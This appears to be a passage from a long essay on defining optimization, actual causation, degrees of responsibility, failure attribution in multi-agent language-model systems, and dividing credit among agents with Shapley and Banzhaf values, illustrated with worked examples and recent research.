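A third proposal requires an optimizer to sense the state of something, to have at least two possible behaviours, and to choose between them based on what it senses in a way that tends to raise the objective. A bottle cap doesn't qualify because it senses nothing and has only one behaviour. A liver senses the state of the blood but not its owner's bank balance, so it doesn't count as optimizing his income. This proposal seems to me the most promising of the three, and it excludes a case that Bostock's test of freezing a component does not. Under that test the cap correctly scores zero, but the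 liver would still get credit for protecting its owner's income, because he might lose a day's pay if his liver couldn't respond to a night of drinking.

In *The ground of optimization*, Flint replies that the bottle is not an optimizing system, because water that gets out has no tendency to go back in. As for the liver, he thinks the question of which part does the optimizing often has no answer. This avoids giving the liver credit for the money, but it leaves open who or what should get the credit.

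Comparing outcomes also doesn't give Filan the definition he wanted. He worried that someone might train a program to score well in some environment without realizing that it had become an optimizer with a goal of its own, and he wanted a definition that would let people detect this from the code before they ran it. When he later reviewed his essay, he wrote that, as far as he knew, nobody had developed one.

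### The master behind the chair

The cap and the liver pass the test without being optimizers. *Frankfurt-style counterexamples for definitions of optimization*, by Filan, describes an optimizer that fails it, adapting a type of thought experiment named after the philosopher Harry Frankfurt. Someone decides to commit a murder and does so, unaware that a chip in her brain would have forced her to if she had decided against it. She couldn't have avoided the killing, but she still seems responsible for it.

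In Filan's version, he plays Go and thinks carefully about each move. Unknown to him, the Go master Shin Jinseo stands behind him and will take over if Filan vanishes or starts to play very badly. Suppose Filan would win 70% of the time and Shin 99%. Filan's contribution to his side's chance of winning is then 0.70 − 0.99 = −0.29, as if he were trying to lose. Filan thinks Flint's definition gives the right answer here, though perhaps only against a weaker opponent.

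One reader argued that Filan's failure to hand over to Shin is a shortcoming if his only goal is for his side to win, but that he may be optimizing very well if he wants to win *by himself* or to have fun. The reader would accept only simple goals, as Kosoy does, to stop people from inventing a goal to fit any behaviour.

The reader admitted that this doesn't handle mistakes, such as not knowing that Shin is there. He imagined a woman who has spent her life in a room with one button. People outside have given her every possible proof that the button creates beautiful paintings, but it destroys them. She loves paintings, so she presses it often, and if we simply compare outcomes, she seems to want to destroy them. We could instead average over all the worlds in which she might have seen the same evidence, since in most of them the button would create paintings. But this requires a probability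 for each world. If we use our own probabilities, anyone with different ones will look foolish to us, and if we use hers, we first have to find out what they are.

### Holding some facts fixed

Filan's moves won the game whatever his goal is, so the comparison must be leaving something out. Philosophers call his case *preemption*, because one cause acts before a backup that would have had the same result. In *overdetermination*, several causes act together, and each would have been enough on its own.

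Suppose Kate and Luke want to kill the same man. In the first story they fire at the same moment, and either bullet would have killed him. In the second, only Kate fires, but Luke would have killed him if she hadn't. In both stories the man would have died without Kate's shot, so her contribution is zero. Luke's contribution is also zero in the first story, which suggests that neither of them had any part in the death.

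The computer scientists Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl developed an account of *actual causation* to deal with such cases. They describe a situation with variables, and with equations for how each variable depends on the others. In the second story, K is 1 if Kate fires, L is 1 if Luke fires, and D is 1 if the man dies:

L = 1 − K

D = 1 if K = 1 or L = 1, and otherwise 0

Under Halpern's 2015 version of the definition of causation, an event is a cause of an outcome if three conditions hold. First, both happened. Second, changing the event while holding some other facts as they actually were would have prevented the outcome. Third, no smaller part of the event meets the first two conditions.

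Because Luke didn't fire in the second story, we hold L at 0. The man would then have lived if Kate hadn't fired, so her shot is a cause of his death. Luke would really have fired if Kate hadn't, but holding L at 0 isolates the effect of what she did. In the Go game, we hold fixed the fact that Shin never played. If Filan had stopped making moves, his side would have lost, so his moves caused the win.

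In the first story, Kate and Luke both fired, and if we hold Luke's shot fixed, the man dies whatever Kate does. According to the 2015 version, the two shots together are the cause, and each is part of it. The 2005 version also lets us suppose, with some restrictions, that Luke didn't fire. The death then depends on Kate, so each shot is a cause by itself.

The result also depends on which variables we include. Suppose Kate and Luke both fire, but Kate's bullet arrives first. If the only variables are who fired and whether the man died, this looks the same as overdetermination. We have to add a variable for whether Luke's bullet hits a living man, and hold it at "no", to find that Kate killed him. Halpern and Pearl accept that what counts as a cause depends on the model.

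This account fixes the Go example but not the liver example. The liver and the alarm clock are both causes of their owner's income, but causing an outcome is different from steering toward it.

### How close the vote was

Whether something is a cause is a yes-or-no question. Hana Chockler and Halpern (2004), in *Responsibility and Blame*, added a measure of how far an agent was from being decisive:

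degree of responsibility = 1/(k + 1)

Here k is the smallest number of changes to other facts that would make the outcome depend on the agent. An agent that wasn't a cause gets 0.

Suppose eleven people vote and a majority wins. If the result is 6–5, any of the six voters in the majority could have reversed it alone, so k is 0 and each has a responsibility of 1. If the result is 11–0, five others would have to switch before one voter could decide the result, so each has a responsibility of 1/6. A 7–4 result gives each voter in the majority 1/2, and an 8–3 result gives each 1/3. The plain comparison gives them all zero in every case except 6–5. When Kate and Luke fire together, each has a responsibility of 1/2. When Luke is only the backup, Kate has a responsibility of 1, because L was already 0 and holding it there changes nothing. Responsibilities don't have to add up to 1, so they aren't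 shares of the credit.

Chockler and Halpern distinguish responsibility from *blame*, which depends on what the agent knew. Suppose ten marksmen fire at a prisoner, but only one rifle has a live bullet and nobody knows which. The marksman with the live bullet has a responsibility of 1, and the others have 0. Each marksman's blame is the degree of responsibility they could have expected before firing, which is 1/10.

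One objection is that k depends on how we count changes. Suppose the vote was 11–0, but a party leader told five of the voters how to vote. If we count those five votes separately, a voter outside the party has a responsibility of 1/6. If we count the leader's instruction as one fact, changing it is enough to make that voter decisive, and the responsibility is 1/2.

The formula also counts every change as equally easy, although a colleague who nearly voted the other way would have switched much more readily than one who was never going to. Halpern and the philosopher Christopher Hitchcock later proposed grading a cause higher when the alternative situation in which it makes a difference is more normal.

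Finally, k measures only the shortest route to being decisive, not how many such routes there are. In a 7–4 vote, each voter on the winning side would have been decisive if any one of the other six had switched. When Kate and Luke fire together, only a change by Luke could make Kate decisive, yet both cases give 1/2. The psychologists Ro'i Zultan, Tobias Gerstenberg and David Lagnado proposed in 2012 that the number of routes should count as well. In a later study they found that people's judgements of responsibility also depend on how important someone's contribution looked in advance.

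### When nobody doubts the choice

All these tests assume that the agent could have acted differently. Any of a dictator's ten armed bodyguards could kill him, but he chose them because they wouldn't, so it isn't obvious that his survival depends on each guard's choice.

One view is that we should not treat a person as making a decision if his character and known aims already settle it. On this view, predictable guards are a fixed part of the situation, like the palace walls, and whoever selected them gets the credit for the dictator's survival. The opposite view is that predictability is irrelevant. Astronomers may predict an asteroid's impact years in advance, but there would still be no crater without the asteroid.

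The two views also differ in how they imagine a guard shooting. We can change only his choice and leave the past as it was, as the do-operator does. The dictator then dies, so the dictator's survival depends on every guard, and each has a responsibility of 1. Or we can ask what would have led the guard to shoot. He would have had to be disloyal already, in which case the dictator would probably have rejected him and hired someone else. The dictator then survives, and the guard's contribution is zero. Weather raises the same problem, because for Texas to have had no storm today, the weather in neighbouring states would have had to be different for days.

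To find out whether the outcome depended on a choice, I think we should change only that choice. The other method replaces the guard with the next candidate for his job, which answers a different question. It would also give the least credit to the most reliable people, such as a friend who has never failed to get anyone to the airport. But predictability matters for planning. A plan for a coup shouldn't rely on a loyal guard changing his mind, even though illness or a sudden change of heart is always possible.

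### Rewards for teams of learning agents

Researchers who train several AI agents to work together have used the with-and-without comparison for decades. If every agent receives the team's total reward, each one finds it hard to tell whether its own action helped. David Wolpert and Kagan Tumer therefore proposed *difference rewards* around 2000:

Dᵢ = G(everyone's actions) − G(the same, but with a default action for agent i)

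G is the team's reward. The second term doesn't depend on what agent i does, so an action raises its difference reward exactly when it raises the team's reward. Subtracting that term also removes much of the variation that the other agents cause.

Suppose three drones have to photograph as many different sites as possible, and the default action is to stay on the ground. Drones A and B both photograph a lighthouse, while C photographs a harbour, so the team's reward is 2. C's difference reward is 1, but A and B each get 0, because if either had stayed on the ground, the other would still have photographed the lighthouse. Giving neither of them credit is as odd as saying that neither Kate nor Luke killed anyone, but the 0 is a useful training signal because A could do better elsewhere. If A flies to a quarry instead, the team's reward rises to 3 and A's difference reward to 1. But if A and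 B both move to the quarry, each gets 0 again.

Jakob Foerster and colleagues (2018), in *Counterfactual Multi-Agent Policy Gradients*, avoid having to choose a default action. They compare an agent's action with the average of what it might have done under its own current policy:

Aᵢ = Q(u) − Σ πᵢ(u′) · Q(u with agent i's action replaced by u′), where the sum runs over agent i's possible actions u′

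u is the combination of actions that the team took, πᵢ(u′) is the probability that agent i chooses u′, and Q is the total reward that the team can expect. A neural network learns to estimate Q, so the researchers don't have to simulate every alternative. They tested the method on battles between small groups of units in the video game StarCraft.

Suppose A chooses the lighthouse or the quarry with equal probability, while B photographs the lighthouse and C the harbour. The team reward would be 2 if A chose the lighthouse and 3 if it chose the quarry, so the average is 2.5. A gets a credit of −0.5 for the lighthouse and +0.5 for the quarry. Once A has learned to choose the quarry every time, the average is 3 and A gets 0. So a fully predictable agent gets no credit by this method, like the bodyguards on the first view. This is fine for training, because A has nothing left to learn about this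 choice, but it would be a poor measure of what A does for the team.

### Finding the agent that made a team fail

Since 2025, researchers have asked the same question about teams of language models. One agent might plan, another search the web, a third write code and a fourth check the answer. *Failure attribution* is the task of identifying the agent and the step responsible for a wrong answer.

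The first benchmark for this, Who&When, contains 184 failed runs that experts labelled by hand. According to *BLADE* (Guo, Long and Zhang, 2026), the benchmark defines a decisive error as the earliest step whose correction would have led to success, if everything before it stayed the same and everything after it adapted. This is the with-and-without test again, with a correct step replacing the wrong one.

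Language models were at first bad at identifying which agent and which step caused a failure. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) cites accuracies of 53.5% for the agent and 14.2% for the step. Guo and colleagues illustrate the difficulty with a run about the birthplaces of US presidents. A program correctly found that Braintree and Honolulu are the two farthest apart. The next agent misread this as Honolulu and Quincy, and the mistake carried through to the final answer. Someone reading the log has to distinguish the agent that introduced the error from agents that only repeated it.

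Their method therefore examines how each agent uses the information it receives, and looks for errors that the agent introduces, passes on or repairs. The model that makes these judgements then rereads the whole log with these findings and picks the decisive step. On 1,228 failed runs, the method was 2.2 to 11.1 percentage points more accurate than having the same model read the log once, depending on the type of run.

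In *Seeing the Whole Elephant*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) attribute part of the difficulty to the logs, which record what the agents wrote but not the instructions and messages they received. They estimate that in at least 21% of the Who&When runs, this missing information prevents developers from reliably finding the error. Their dataset, TraceElephant, has complete records of 220 failed runs. Removing the inputs and system descriptions cut one method's accuracy at finding the faulty step from 30% to 17%.

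The two rules also assign responsibility differently. Suppose one agent invents a fact and a second agent, assigned to check facts, misses it. Correcting either error would have made the run succeed. The rule in Who&When picks the agent that invented the fact because its error came first. Chen and colleagues pick the checker because the team could still have recovered until the checker failed. The with-and-without test can't settle this, since the outcome depended on both agents. Each rule adds an assumption about whose job it was to prevent the failure.

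Experts often disagree for similar reasons. For *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (In, Kim and colleagues, 2026), three experts independently labeled 289 logs and disagreed about the faulty step in up to about 60% of cases. For example, one expert might think the team should have searched the web first, while another finds it acceptable to start by writing code. The paper therefore ranks steps by how many experts blame them. It also reports that language models identify many of the steps the experts blamed when asked several times, and concludes that earlier benchmarks had marked reasonable answers as wrong.

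Some runs have no decisive error. If two mistakes are each enough to ruin the answer, correcting only one doesn't help. In such runs, *DCFA* (2026) chooses the step whose correction would reduce the failure most. *CausalLoss-Fin* (2026), which studies losses by financial agents, splits the credit evenly between two such faults. Each fault's degree of responsibility would also be 1/2.

Researchers can avoid disputes about labels by causing the failures themselves. *AgenTracer* used injected faults and replayed runs to train a small model, which beat much larger ones on Who&When by up to 18.18%. *Who&When Pro* replays the start of a successful run exactly and then injects an error. It contains 12,326 failed runs and includes only runs in which the error turned success into failure, as *ReCast* (2026) explains. This makes it much clearer that the labelled step caused the failure.

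But injected errors can be easy to find from cues that have nothing to do with the mistake itself. Xu and Gao (2026), in *Auditing Failure Attribution*, examined 311 runs of an agent that plays a text game. In nearly all of them, the agent's written reasoning stopped at the injected error, so choosing the last step with any reasoning was right 99.7% of the time. Models trained on these labels scored at least as well. When Xu and Gao added plausible reasoning after the error, the trained models' scores fell by 31 to 99 percentage points, while the scores of two models without this training fell by at most 9. *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (2026) notes that a step's position can also reveal the label, and so reports only how much a method improves on guessing from position.

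Xu and Gao found a similar weakness in AFTraj, which mixes injected errors with natural ones. GPT-4.1 tied overall with a simple classifier that uses only the words of the current step. The classifier scored 65.7% on injected errors, compared with 48.1% for GPT-4.1, but only 20.0% on natural errors, compared with 54.5%. In a third dataset, Aegis, blaming every agent scored 49.2% on a measure that gives partial credit, while GPT-4.1 scored 50.0%. However, blaming every agent identified exactly the right agents only 1.5% of the time, compared with 20.7% for GPT-4.1.

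| Dataset | Failed runs | Method | Right agent | Right step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who&When | 184 | Language models read the log | 53.5% | 14.2% |
| TraceElephant | 220 | An agent searches the full record | 65.9% | 30.3% |
| TraceElephant | 220 | The same, and re-runs suspect steps | 66.7% | 33.3% |
| Who&When Pro, text game | 311 | GPT-4.1 reads the log | not reported | 58.8% |
| AFTraj, test set | 163 | GPT-4.1 reads the log as it grows | not reported | 50.3% |

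The rows aren't directly comparable, because the datasets differ in their runs and labels. In the TraceElephant tests, the methods also received the correct answer to the task, and they did worse without it.

Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026), in *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual*, object that researchers often judge causes by reading what happened, even though they define causes by what would have happened otherwise. In one collection of attacks on AI agents, 84.9% of the successful attacks reached the agent through responses from online services. But 84.6% of all the tasks they could classify delivered the attack that way, so the first figure doesn't show that such responses are especially dangerous. They want researchers to return to a saved point in the run, change only the suspected part of the agent's history, and let the agent continue.

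Restarting a run to test one agent's effect requires a saved state that matches the original run. Pakhomov and Nijkamp tested 24 saved states in a simulation where tools sometimes fail at random, using a fixed program instead of a language model. When they restarted each state five times with the same random seed, the copies always agreed. But the copies differed from the original run in 9 of the 24 states when tools failed 5% of the time, and in 20 when tools failed 20% of the time. The saved states didn't include how far the original run had got through its sequence of random numbers. Once the researchers saved that too, every copy matched the original. The final grade was the same in every case, so checking only the grades would have missed the problem.

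Researchers also have to decide which facts to hold fixed. Suppose an agent deletes a file by mistake and later fails. If researchers remove the deletion from the agent's history but leave the file missing, they learn only how the record of the mistake affected the agent. To learn what the deletion itself did, they have to go back to before it happened. The difference can be large. In one experiment that Pakhomov and Nijkamp cite, coding agents fixed 58.9% of bugs when each task began with a correct copy of the program, but only 36.5% when they continued from the results of earlier tasks.

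## Dividing credit among several agents

Restarting a run with one agent's mistake corrected shows how much the result depended on that agent. When several agents contribute to a result, their individual effects, measured this way, rarely add up to what they achieved together.

### Four organizations and one benefit

Suppose four organizations work on a project with a benefit of x, and the project fails if any of them drops out. Each one's *counterfactual impact*, its score on the with-and-without test, is then x. Adding the four scores gives 4x, though the project produced only x.

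These scores are consistent because each compares the actual world with a different alternative. To score one organization, we imagine a world where it is absent and the other three do whatever they would have done without it. To score all four together, we imagine a world where none of them takes part, and the difference from the actual world is x. The sum of the separate scores measures neither one organization's effect nor the effect of all four together.

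The same thing happens with one person's acts. Suppose a woman pulls a drowning child from a pond, calls an ambulance and gives first aid until it arrives. If the child would have died without any one of these steps, each act saved the child's life, but she saved only one child. *Everyone's Making This Obvious Mistake All The Time* gives the example of a debater who wins by two votes to one. The debater and both judges who voted for her were each necessary for the win.

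The scores can also add up to too little. Newton and Leibniz each invented calculus, and if either would have done so without the other, both score zero, as Kate and Luke do when they fire together. Dividing the scores by the number of people doesn't fix this, because they would still be zero.

Individual impacts can also add up to less than the total when people react to each other. Suppose a charity spends $1 million on mosquito nets. Without the charity, a government agency would have spent $500,000 on nets, but it now spends that money on something half as useful. Together they do as much good as $1.25 million worth of nets. Without the charity, the figure would have been $500,000, so the charity's impact is $750,000. Without the agency, it would have been $1 million, so the agency's impact is $250,000. The two impacts add up to $1 million, which is $250,000 less than the total.

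### Parfit's rescue missions

One way to divide credit is to give each agent an equal share of the total. In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), the philosopher Derek Parfit calls this the "Share-of-the-Total View" and argues that it leads people to make terrible decisions.

In his first example, rising water has trapped a hundred miners. Four people standing on a platform would be just heavy enough to raise the lift and save them. Four other people are ready to do this, and you could either join them or save ten people somewhere else by yourself. If you join, five people save a hundred, so your share is 20 lives, more than the ten you could save alone. But the other four can save the miners without you, so if you join them, the ten people die and no one extra is saved.

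Suppose instead that there are only three other rescuers, so the miners will die unless you help, and that you could save fifty people elsewhere. Your share of the rescue would be 25 lives, so on this view you should leave, even though fifty people would then survive instead of a hundred.

Parfit tries to repair the view by including your effect on other people's shares. When the other four don't need you, joining them lowers each of their shares from 25 to 20. That total loss of 20 cancels your own share of 20, so your credit is zero. When the other three do need you, joining them raises each of their shares from 0 to 25. That total gain of 75, added to your own 25, gives you a credit of 100. Both answers are now right, but the credit is no longer shared, because each person gets credit for the whole difference they make, as in the with-and-without test.

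Parfit accepts that this changes what it means to benefit someone. Suppose you can save either one person's life or another person's arm. Somebody else will certainly save the life if you don't, but only you can save the arm. On his account, saving the life benefits nobody, so you should save the arm.

Parfit thinks that the combined effects of several people's acts matter too, not only the effects of each single act. If five people stand on the platform when four would be enough, none of them makes a difference, yet together they save a hundred miners. Parfit says that an act like Kate's or Luke's can be wrong even if it makes no difference, because it belongs to a set of acts that together cause harm. The group responsible is the *smallest* group whose members could have prevented the harm by all acting differently. Without that restriction, we could add anyone to the group. The man would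 also have lived if Kate, Luke and Fred Astaire had all acted differently, but Astaire had nothing to do with his death.

With five people on the platform, the lift would have failed if any two of them had stayed away. There are ten such pairs, so there is no single smallest group.

*The Second Mistake in Moral Mathematics* (2004) discusses an objection by the philosopher Ben Eggleston. He thinks Parfit's appeal to sets of acts commits Parfit to saying that merely taking part can matter, which conflicts with Parfit's reasons for rejecting equal shares. If you join four rescuers who don't need you, you belong to a group that saves a hundred people. One possible reply is to compare complete sets of acts. If the four save the hundred without you while you save ten others elsewhere, the five of you save 110, so you have no reason to join them. This reply gives the right advice, but only because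 it gives no weight to taking part.

Parfit was asking what people should do. Dividing a prize or a bill among several people is a different problem, because the shares must add up to a fixed amount.

### The Shapley value

The mathematician Lloyd Shapley proposed a solution in 1951. Imagine that the agents join the project one at a time, and credit each newcomer with the improvement that follows. An agent's *Shapley value* is its average credit over all the orders in which they could have joined:

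φᵢ = Σ [ s! (n − s − 1)! / n! ] · ( v(S and i) − v(S) ), where the sum runs over every group S that doesn't include i

Here n is the number of agents, s is the number in the group S, and v(S) is what that group would achieve without the others. The fraction in square brackets is the share of all orders in which exactly the members of S join before agent i.

With two agents there are only two orders. The charity adds $1 million if it comes first and $750,000 if it comes second, so its Shapley value is the average, $875,000. The agency adds $500,000 if it comes first and $250,000 if it comes second, so its Shapley value is $375,000. The two values add up to the total of $1.25 million. With the four organizations, only the last to join adds anything. Each is last in a quarter of the orders, so each gets x/4.

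Shapley proved that his formula is the only one that meets four conditions:

- Efficiency: the shares add up to the total.
- Symmetry: two agents get the same share if they would add the same amount to every group.
- Null player: an agent that adds nothing to any group gets nothing.
- Additivity: if the same agents work on two projects, an agent's share of the combined result is the sum of its shares in each.

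The invention of calculus by Newton and Leibniz shows how these conditions determine each person's share. Let the invention be worth 1, whether one or both of them are present. We can write its value as 1 if Newton is present, plus 1 if Leibniz is present, minus 1 if both are. Newton gets all of the first term, none of the second and half of the third, so his share is 1 + 0 − ½ = ½. We can write the value of any joint project as a sum of terms like these, each of which requires everyone in some group, and the conditions determine how to divide each term.

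The *Banzhaf value* gives every group the same weight instead of every order:

βᵢ = (1/2ⁿ⁻¹) · Σ ( v(S and i) − v(S) )

In 1946, Lionel Penrose devised a measure of voting power that was later named after John Banzhaf. It is the probability that one person's vote decides the result if everyone else votes by tossing a coin. The table compares the measures for three projects, each worth 100. In the third project, an employer has one job to fill and two equally good applicants.

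| Project | With-and-without test | Shapley value | Banzhaf value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four organizations, all necessary | 100 each | 25 each | 12.5 each |
| Five rescuers where four are enough | 0 each | 20 each | 25 each |
| Employer and two applicants | Employer 100, applicants 0 each | Employer 66.7, applicants 16.7 each | Employer 75, applicants 25 each |

Only the Shapley values add up to 100 in every row. The Banzhaf values add up to 50, 125 and 125. People often rescale them to add up to 100, which gives the employer 60 and each applicant 20.

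### Bits or probabilities

Both formulas need a number for what each group would achieve, and the choice of scale can change the shares considerably. In a hypothetical example, a safe opens with a code of ten digits, each 0 or 1, and allows only one attempt. Ann knows the first five digits. Ben has a note with the last five, written in a cipher that only Ann can read.

| Who takes part | Probability of opening the safe | Gain in bits | Gain in probability |
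|---|---|---|---|
| Neither (a stranger guesses) | 1/1024 | 0 | 0 |
| Ann alone | 1/32 | 5 | 0.030 |
| Ben alone | 1/1024 | 0 | 0 |
| Ann and Ben | 1 | 10 | 0.999 |

The gain in bits is the number of times the probability has doubled. Removing Ann costs 10 bits and removing Ben costs 5, which makes 15, though together they gained only 10. The Shapley value divides the 10 bits as follows:

Ann: ½ · (5 + 10) = 7.5

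Ben: ½ · (0 + 5) = 2.5

If we measure the gain in probability instead, we get

Ann: ½ · (0.030 + 0.999) ≈ 0.51

Ben: ½ · (0 + 0.969) ≈ 0.48

Ann therefore deserves three quarters of the credit when the achievement is measured in bits, but barely more than half when it is measured in probability. Each digit counts equally in bits, so the five digits she knows by herself are half of the achievement. But without Ben's note, those five digits raise the chance of success by only three percentage points, so nearly all of the gain in probability requires both of them.

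Changing the scale's unit or zero point leaves each agent's share of the gain the same, but taking a logarithm can change the shares because it changes the relative size of the steps. Which scale to use depends on what the shares are for. If the safe contains £1,024 and Ann and Ben want to divide the expected gain of £1,023, probability is the natural scale, and it gives Ann £527 and Ben £496. For judging who did more to narrow down the code, bits are more suitable.

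### Agents that oppose each other

The Shapley value also works for agents with conflicting goals. Suppose a saboteur wants the visitor to miss his flight. If neither the friend nor the saboteur acts, the visitor has a 1/8 chance of reaching the airport. If only the friend acts, the visitor is certain to get there. If only the saboteur acts, the chance is 1/64, and if both act, it is 1/8 again.

The friend alone adds 3 bits, the saboteur alone removes 3, and together they add 0. Each has the same effect whether counted first or second, so the friend's share is +3 bits and the saboteur's is −3. The total of 0 doesn't show these two large effects because they cancel.

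The effects no longer look equal when we apply the with-and-without test to probabilities. Removing the friend lowers the chance of arrival from 1/8 to 1/64, a loss of about 0.11. Removing the saboteur raises it from 1/8 to 1, a gain of 0.875. The Shapley shares are about +0.49 and −0.49, because they must sum to the total effect, which is zero.

Shares that add up to the total effect also stop people from earning credit by causing harm and then undoing it. Suppose one person kills a man whose life is worth 100 units, and another brings him back to life. On the with-and-without test, the killer scores 0, because the man ends up alive whether or not the killer acts, while the reviver scores 100. Ozzie Gooen, a forecasting researcher, points out that the two could repeat this a hundred times and claim the credit each time. The Shapley value gives the killer −50 and the reviver +50, for a total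 of 0.

Armstrong considered what he called "opposed" optimization power, which is the optimization power a system has when people are trying to stop it. The friend gains 3 bits without opposition. Against the saboteur, he gains 0 bits relative to the original baseline of 1/8, but still 3 bits relative to the 1/64 that the saboteur would have achieved alone. So we need to decide whether to include the opponent in the baseline.

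Armstrong noticed that a dangerous system would score low on this measure if its goal were almost impossible. He wondered whether the difference between ordinary and opposed power would be a better measure. With the original baseline, the difference is 3 bits for the friend, which is how much the saboteur can reduce his score. But the difference would be zero for a driver whom no saboteur could hinder, and also for a system whose goal is so hard that it makes no progress with or without opposition. The difference shows how vulnerable a system is to opposition, so it is useful only alongside the two scores.

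### Who counts as an agent

We have to list the agents before we can calculate their shares. In *Shapley values II*, Sempere (2020) defends Shapley values as an improvement on counterfactual impact, but also collects puzzles about how to list the agents, some by Gooen.

In one example, Emma sees fifty puppies drowning and can save thirty by herself. She calls Phil over, and together they save all fifty. Emma's Shapley value is the average of 30 and 50, or 40 puppies, and Phil's is 10. But Emma wouldn't exist without her mother. If we count her mother as a third agent, she and Emma get 21.7 puppies each and Phil gets 6.7. Adding grandparents and everyone else whose actions led to the rescue would shrink Emma's share almost to nothing.

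In another puzzle, a rock falls into a pond, and Emma notices thirty drowning puppies only because of the splash. If the rock counts as an agent, it gets half the credit for saving them. Sempere would like a rule that doesn't need to distinguish agents from objects, such as Newton from the apple that fell on him, but suspects that no such coherent rule exists. Leaving out the rock and everything else that happened before Emma saw the puppies gives sensible answers, but someone has to choose that starting point.

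Counting one agent as several also changes the shares, even though the facts stay the same. Suppose a state government vaccinates three million people, and a charity spends $100,000 on reminders that bring in another 500,000. The reminders are useless without the vaccination programme. If we count the government as one agent, the charity gets credit for half of the extra vaccinations, or 250,000, at 40 cents each. If we count it as ten agencies, all of them necessary, the charity gets credit for one eleventh, or about 45,000, at $2.20 each.

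Agents can also gain credit by merging. The two applicants for the job get 16.7 each, or 33.3 together. If they formed a partnership and offered the employer one of them, it would get 50. So agents that all need each other get more credit by splitting up, and agents that could replace each other get more by merging.

Sempere says that the Banzhaf index avoids this problem in yes-or-no cases, and describes it as the Shapley value with a different normalizing constant. The applicants' Banzhaf values of 25 each add up to the partnership's 50. But rescaling the values to total 100 gives the applicants 40 together and the partnership 50, so the problem returns. The two measures also differ by more than a constant, since the employer's share is 60% on the rescaled index and 67% by the Shapley value.

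One of Sempere's suggestions is to fix the list of agents by treating every moment of a person's consciousness as a separate agent. A person's or group's credit would be the sum of the credit for each moment. Regrouping people would then make no difference, and someone who put in more hours of necessary work would get more credit. He admits that nobody can calculate this. The method also leaves out organizations and machines, unless we decide that they have such moments too.

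### Whether to act on one's share

The main argument for using Shapley values to make decisions is that they can help people coordinate. Suppose Alice and Bob have $1,000 each. A large project costs $2,000 and does 15 units of good, while two small projects cost $1,000 each and do 10 units each. If both plan to give to the large project, neither has a reason to switch alone, because that would lower the total from 15 to 10. If both switched, the total would rise to 20. Their Shapley values are 7.5 each for the large project and 10 each for the small ones, so people who wanted a higher Shapley value would choose the small projects.

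But people who look only at the difference they make don't necessarily get stuck with the large project. If Alice and Bob each plan to fund a small one, neither has a reason to change plans. Discussing similar cases, Parfit says that doing the best you can given what others do isn't always enough. You should also ask whether you belong to a group that could do better, and whether you could persuade it to. If Alice calls Bob and they both switch from the large project to small ones, the call does 5 units of good, and she gets credit for that under the with-and-without test.

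Following Shapley values can also make things worse. The philosopher Toby Ord asks what Alice should do if Bob has already paid for half of the large project. Her $1,000 would now do 15 units of good there and only 10 elsewhere, but a simple Shapley calculation still credits her with only 7.5 for the large project. Ord suggests treating Bob's payment as part of the situation and dividing credit only among people whose decisions are still open. Alice is then the only agent, so her Shapley value is the whole difference she makes, and she funds the large project.

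Sempere replies that Bob could exploit this by committing early to his favourite charity, drawing Alice's money away from better ones. Sempere prefers theories of rational choice in which agents choose a general policy, taking into account that others may predict it, though he grants that these theories also have strange implications. If Bob does anticipate Alice's response, she has good reason to adopt a policy of not rewarding such commitments. But she could reach that conclusion by comparing the outcomes of each policy, without calculating any shares.

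*Cooperative or Competitive Altruism, and Antisocial Counterfactuals* applies Shapley values to the race for a Covid vaccine. Suppose three teams each have an independent 50% chance of success. A team makes a difference only if it succeeds and both others fail, which has a probability of 12.5%. Across the three teams, these probabilities add up to 37.5%, but the chance that at least one team succeeds is 87.5%. If a vaccine were worth only three times the cost of one attempt, each team would decide that its attempt wasn't worth making, and there might be no vaccine. The Shapley value instead gives each team a third of the 87.5%, or about 29%.

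One reader objected that 12.5% is correct only for a team that knows the other two will go ahead. If the others might drop out, its chance of making the difference is higher. The teams could also talk to each other and choose the best number of attempts. Suppose success is worth 8 and each attempt costs 2:

| Teams that try | Chance of success | Expected value minus cost |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 4 − 2 = 2 |
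| 2 | 75% | 6 − 4 = 2 |
| 3 | 87.5% | 7 − 6 = 1 |

It would be best for one or two teams to try. But with three teams, each has a Shapley value of 1/3 after costs, so if they all act whenever their share is positive, all three will go ahead. Another participant replied that a positive share only shows that taking part is better than doing nothing, so each team should compare it with its other options. That is true, but a third team whose only alternative is to do nothing would still go ahead under this rule, even though its attempt costs 2 and adds 1.

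Sempere argues that Shapley values handle Parfit's rescue missions correctly if we include what you could have done elsewhere. When four other rescuers are available, he counts any group of four as saving a hundred miners, and any smaller group that includes you as saving ten people. Your Shapley value is then 28 if you go elsewhere and 26 if you join the others. When the rescue needs you, your value is 62.5 if you join and 50 if you leave. Shapley values therefore correctly favor going elsewhere in the first case and joining in the second, whereas equal shares got both cases wrong.

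This works because your choice doesn't affect what the smaller groups would achieve. It affects only the total for everyone together, and your share changes by the change in that total divided by the number of agents. Going elsewhere saves ten more people, so with five agents your share rises by 2. Your share is therefore highest when the total is highest, but you could have found the same choice directly with the with-and-without test. The division can also lead you to the wrong choice when acting has a cost. If the cost to you is more than a fifth of what the extra lives are worth, you would decide not to save them by comparing that cost with your share.

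Giving agents credit for what they *could* have done alone can even reward interference. Suppose paramedics would bring an injured man to a full recovery, worth 100. You push them aside and save his life yourself, but damage his spine, so the result is worth only 60. Without the paramedics you would also have achieved 60. Your Shapley value averages the 60 you add when they are absent and the 40 you subtract when they are present, which gives ½ · (60 − 40) = 10. This is positive, although you made the man worse off by 40.

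The difference an act makes guides decisions better than the agent's share of the credit does, as long as people also consider what they could do together. The vaccine essay's author later agreed that Shapley values were the wrong tool for such decisions, but pointed out that "model the counterfactuals better" doesn't much help people who are trying to cooperate.

Another mistake in dividing credit is to discount the benefit twice. Suppose electing the better candidate would bring $10 billion in benefits, and one vote has a one in ten million chance of deciding the election. The expected benefit of voting is $1,000. Dividing the $10 billion among ten million supporters also gives $1,000 each. But someone who divides the benefit among the supporters and then multiplies by the chance of being decisive will think a vote is worth a hundredth of a cent.

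### Rewards for forecasters and learning agents

Shapley values seem better suited to paying people for joint work. In a forecasting contest, someone with useful information may do better by hiding it or misleading rivals. Sempere argues that paying forecasters in proportion to their Shapley values would encourage them to share what they know. When he rescored an earlier contest using approximate Shapley values, the ranking changed. One experienced forecaster who had done poorly would have done much better, apparently because he had useful information but wasn't used to expressing it as a probability distribution.

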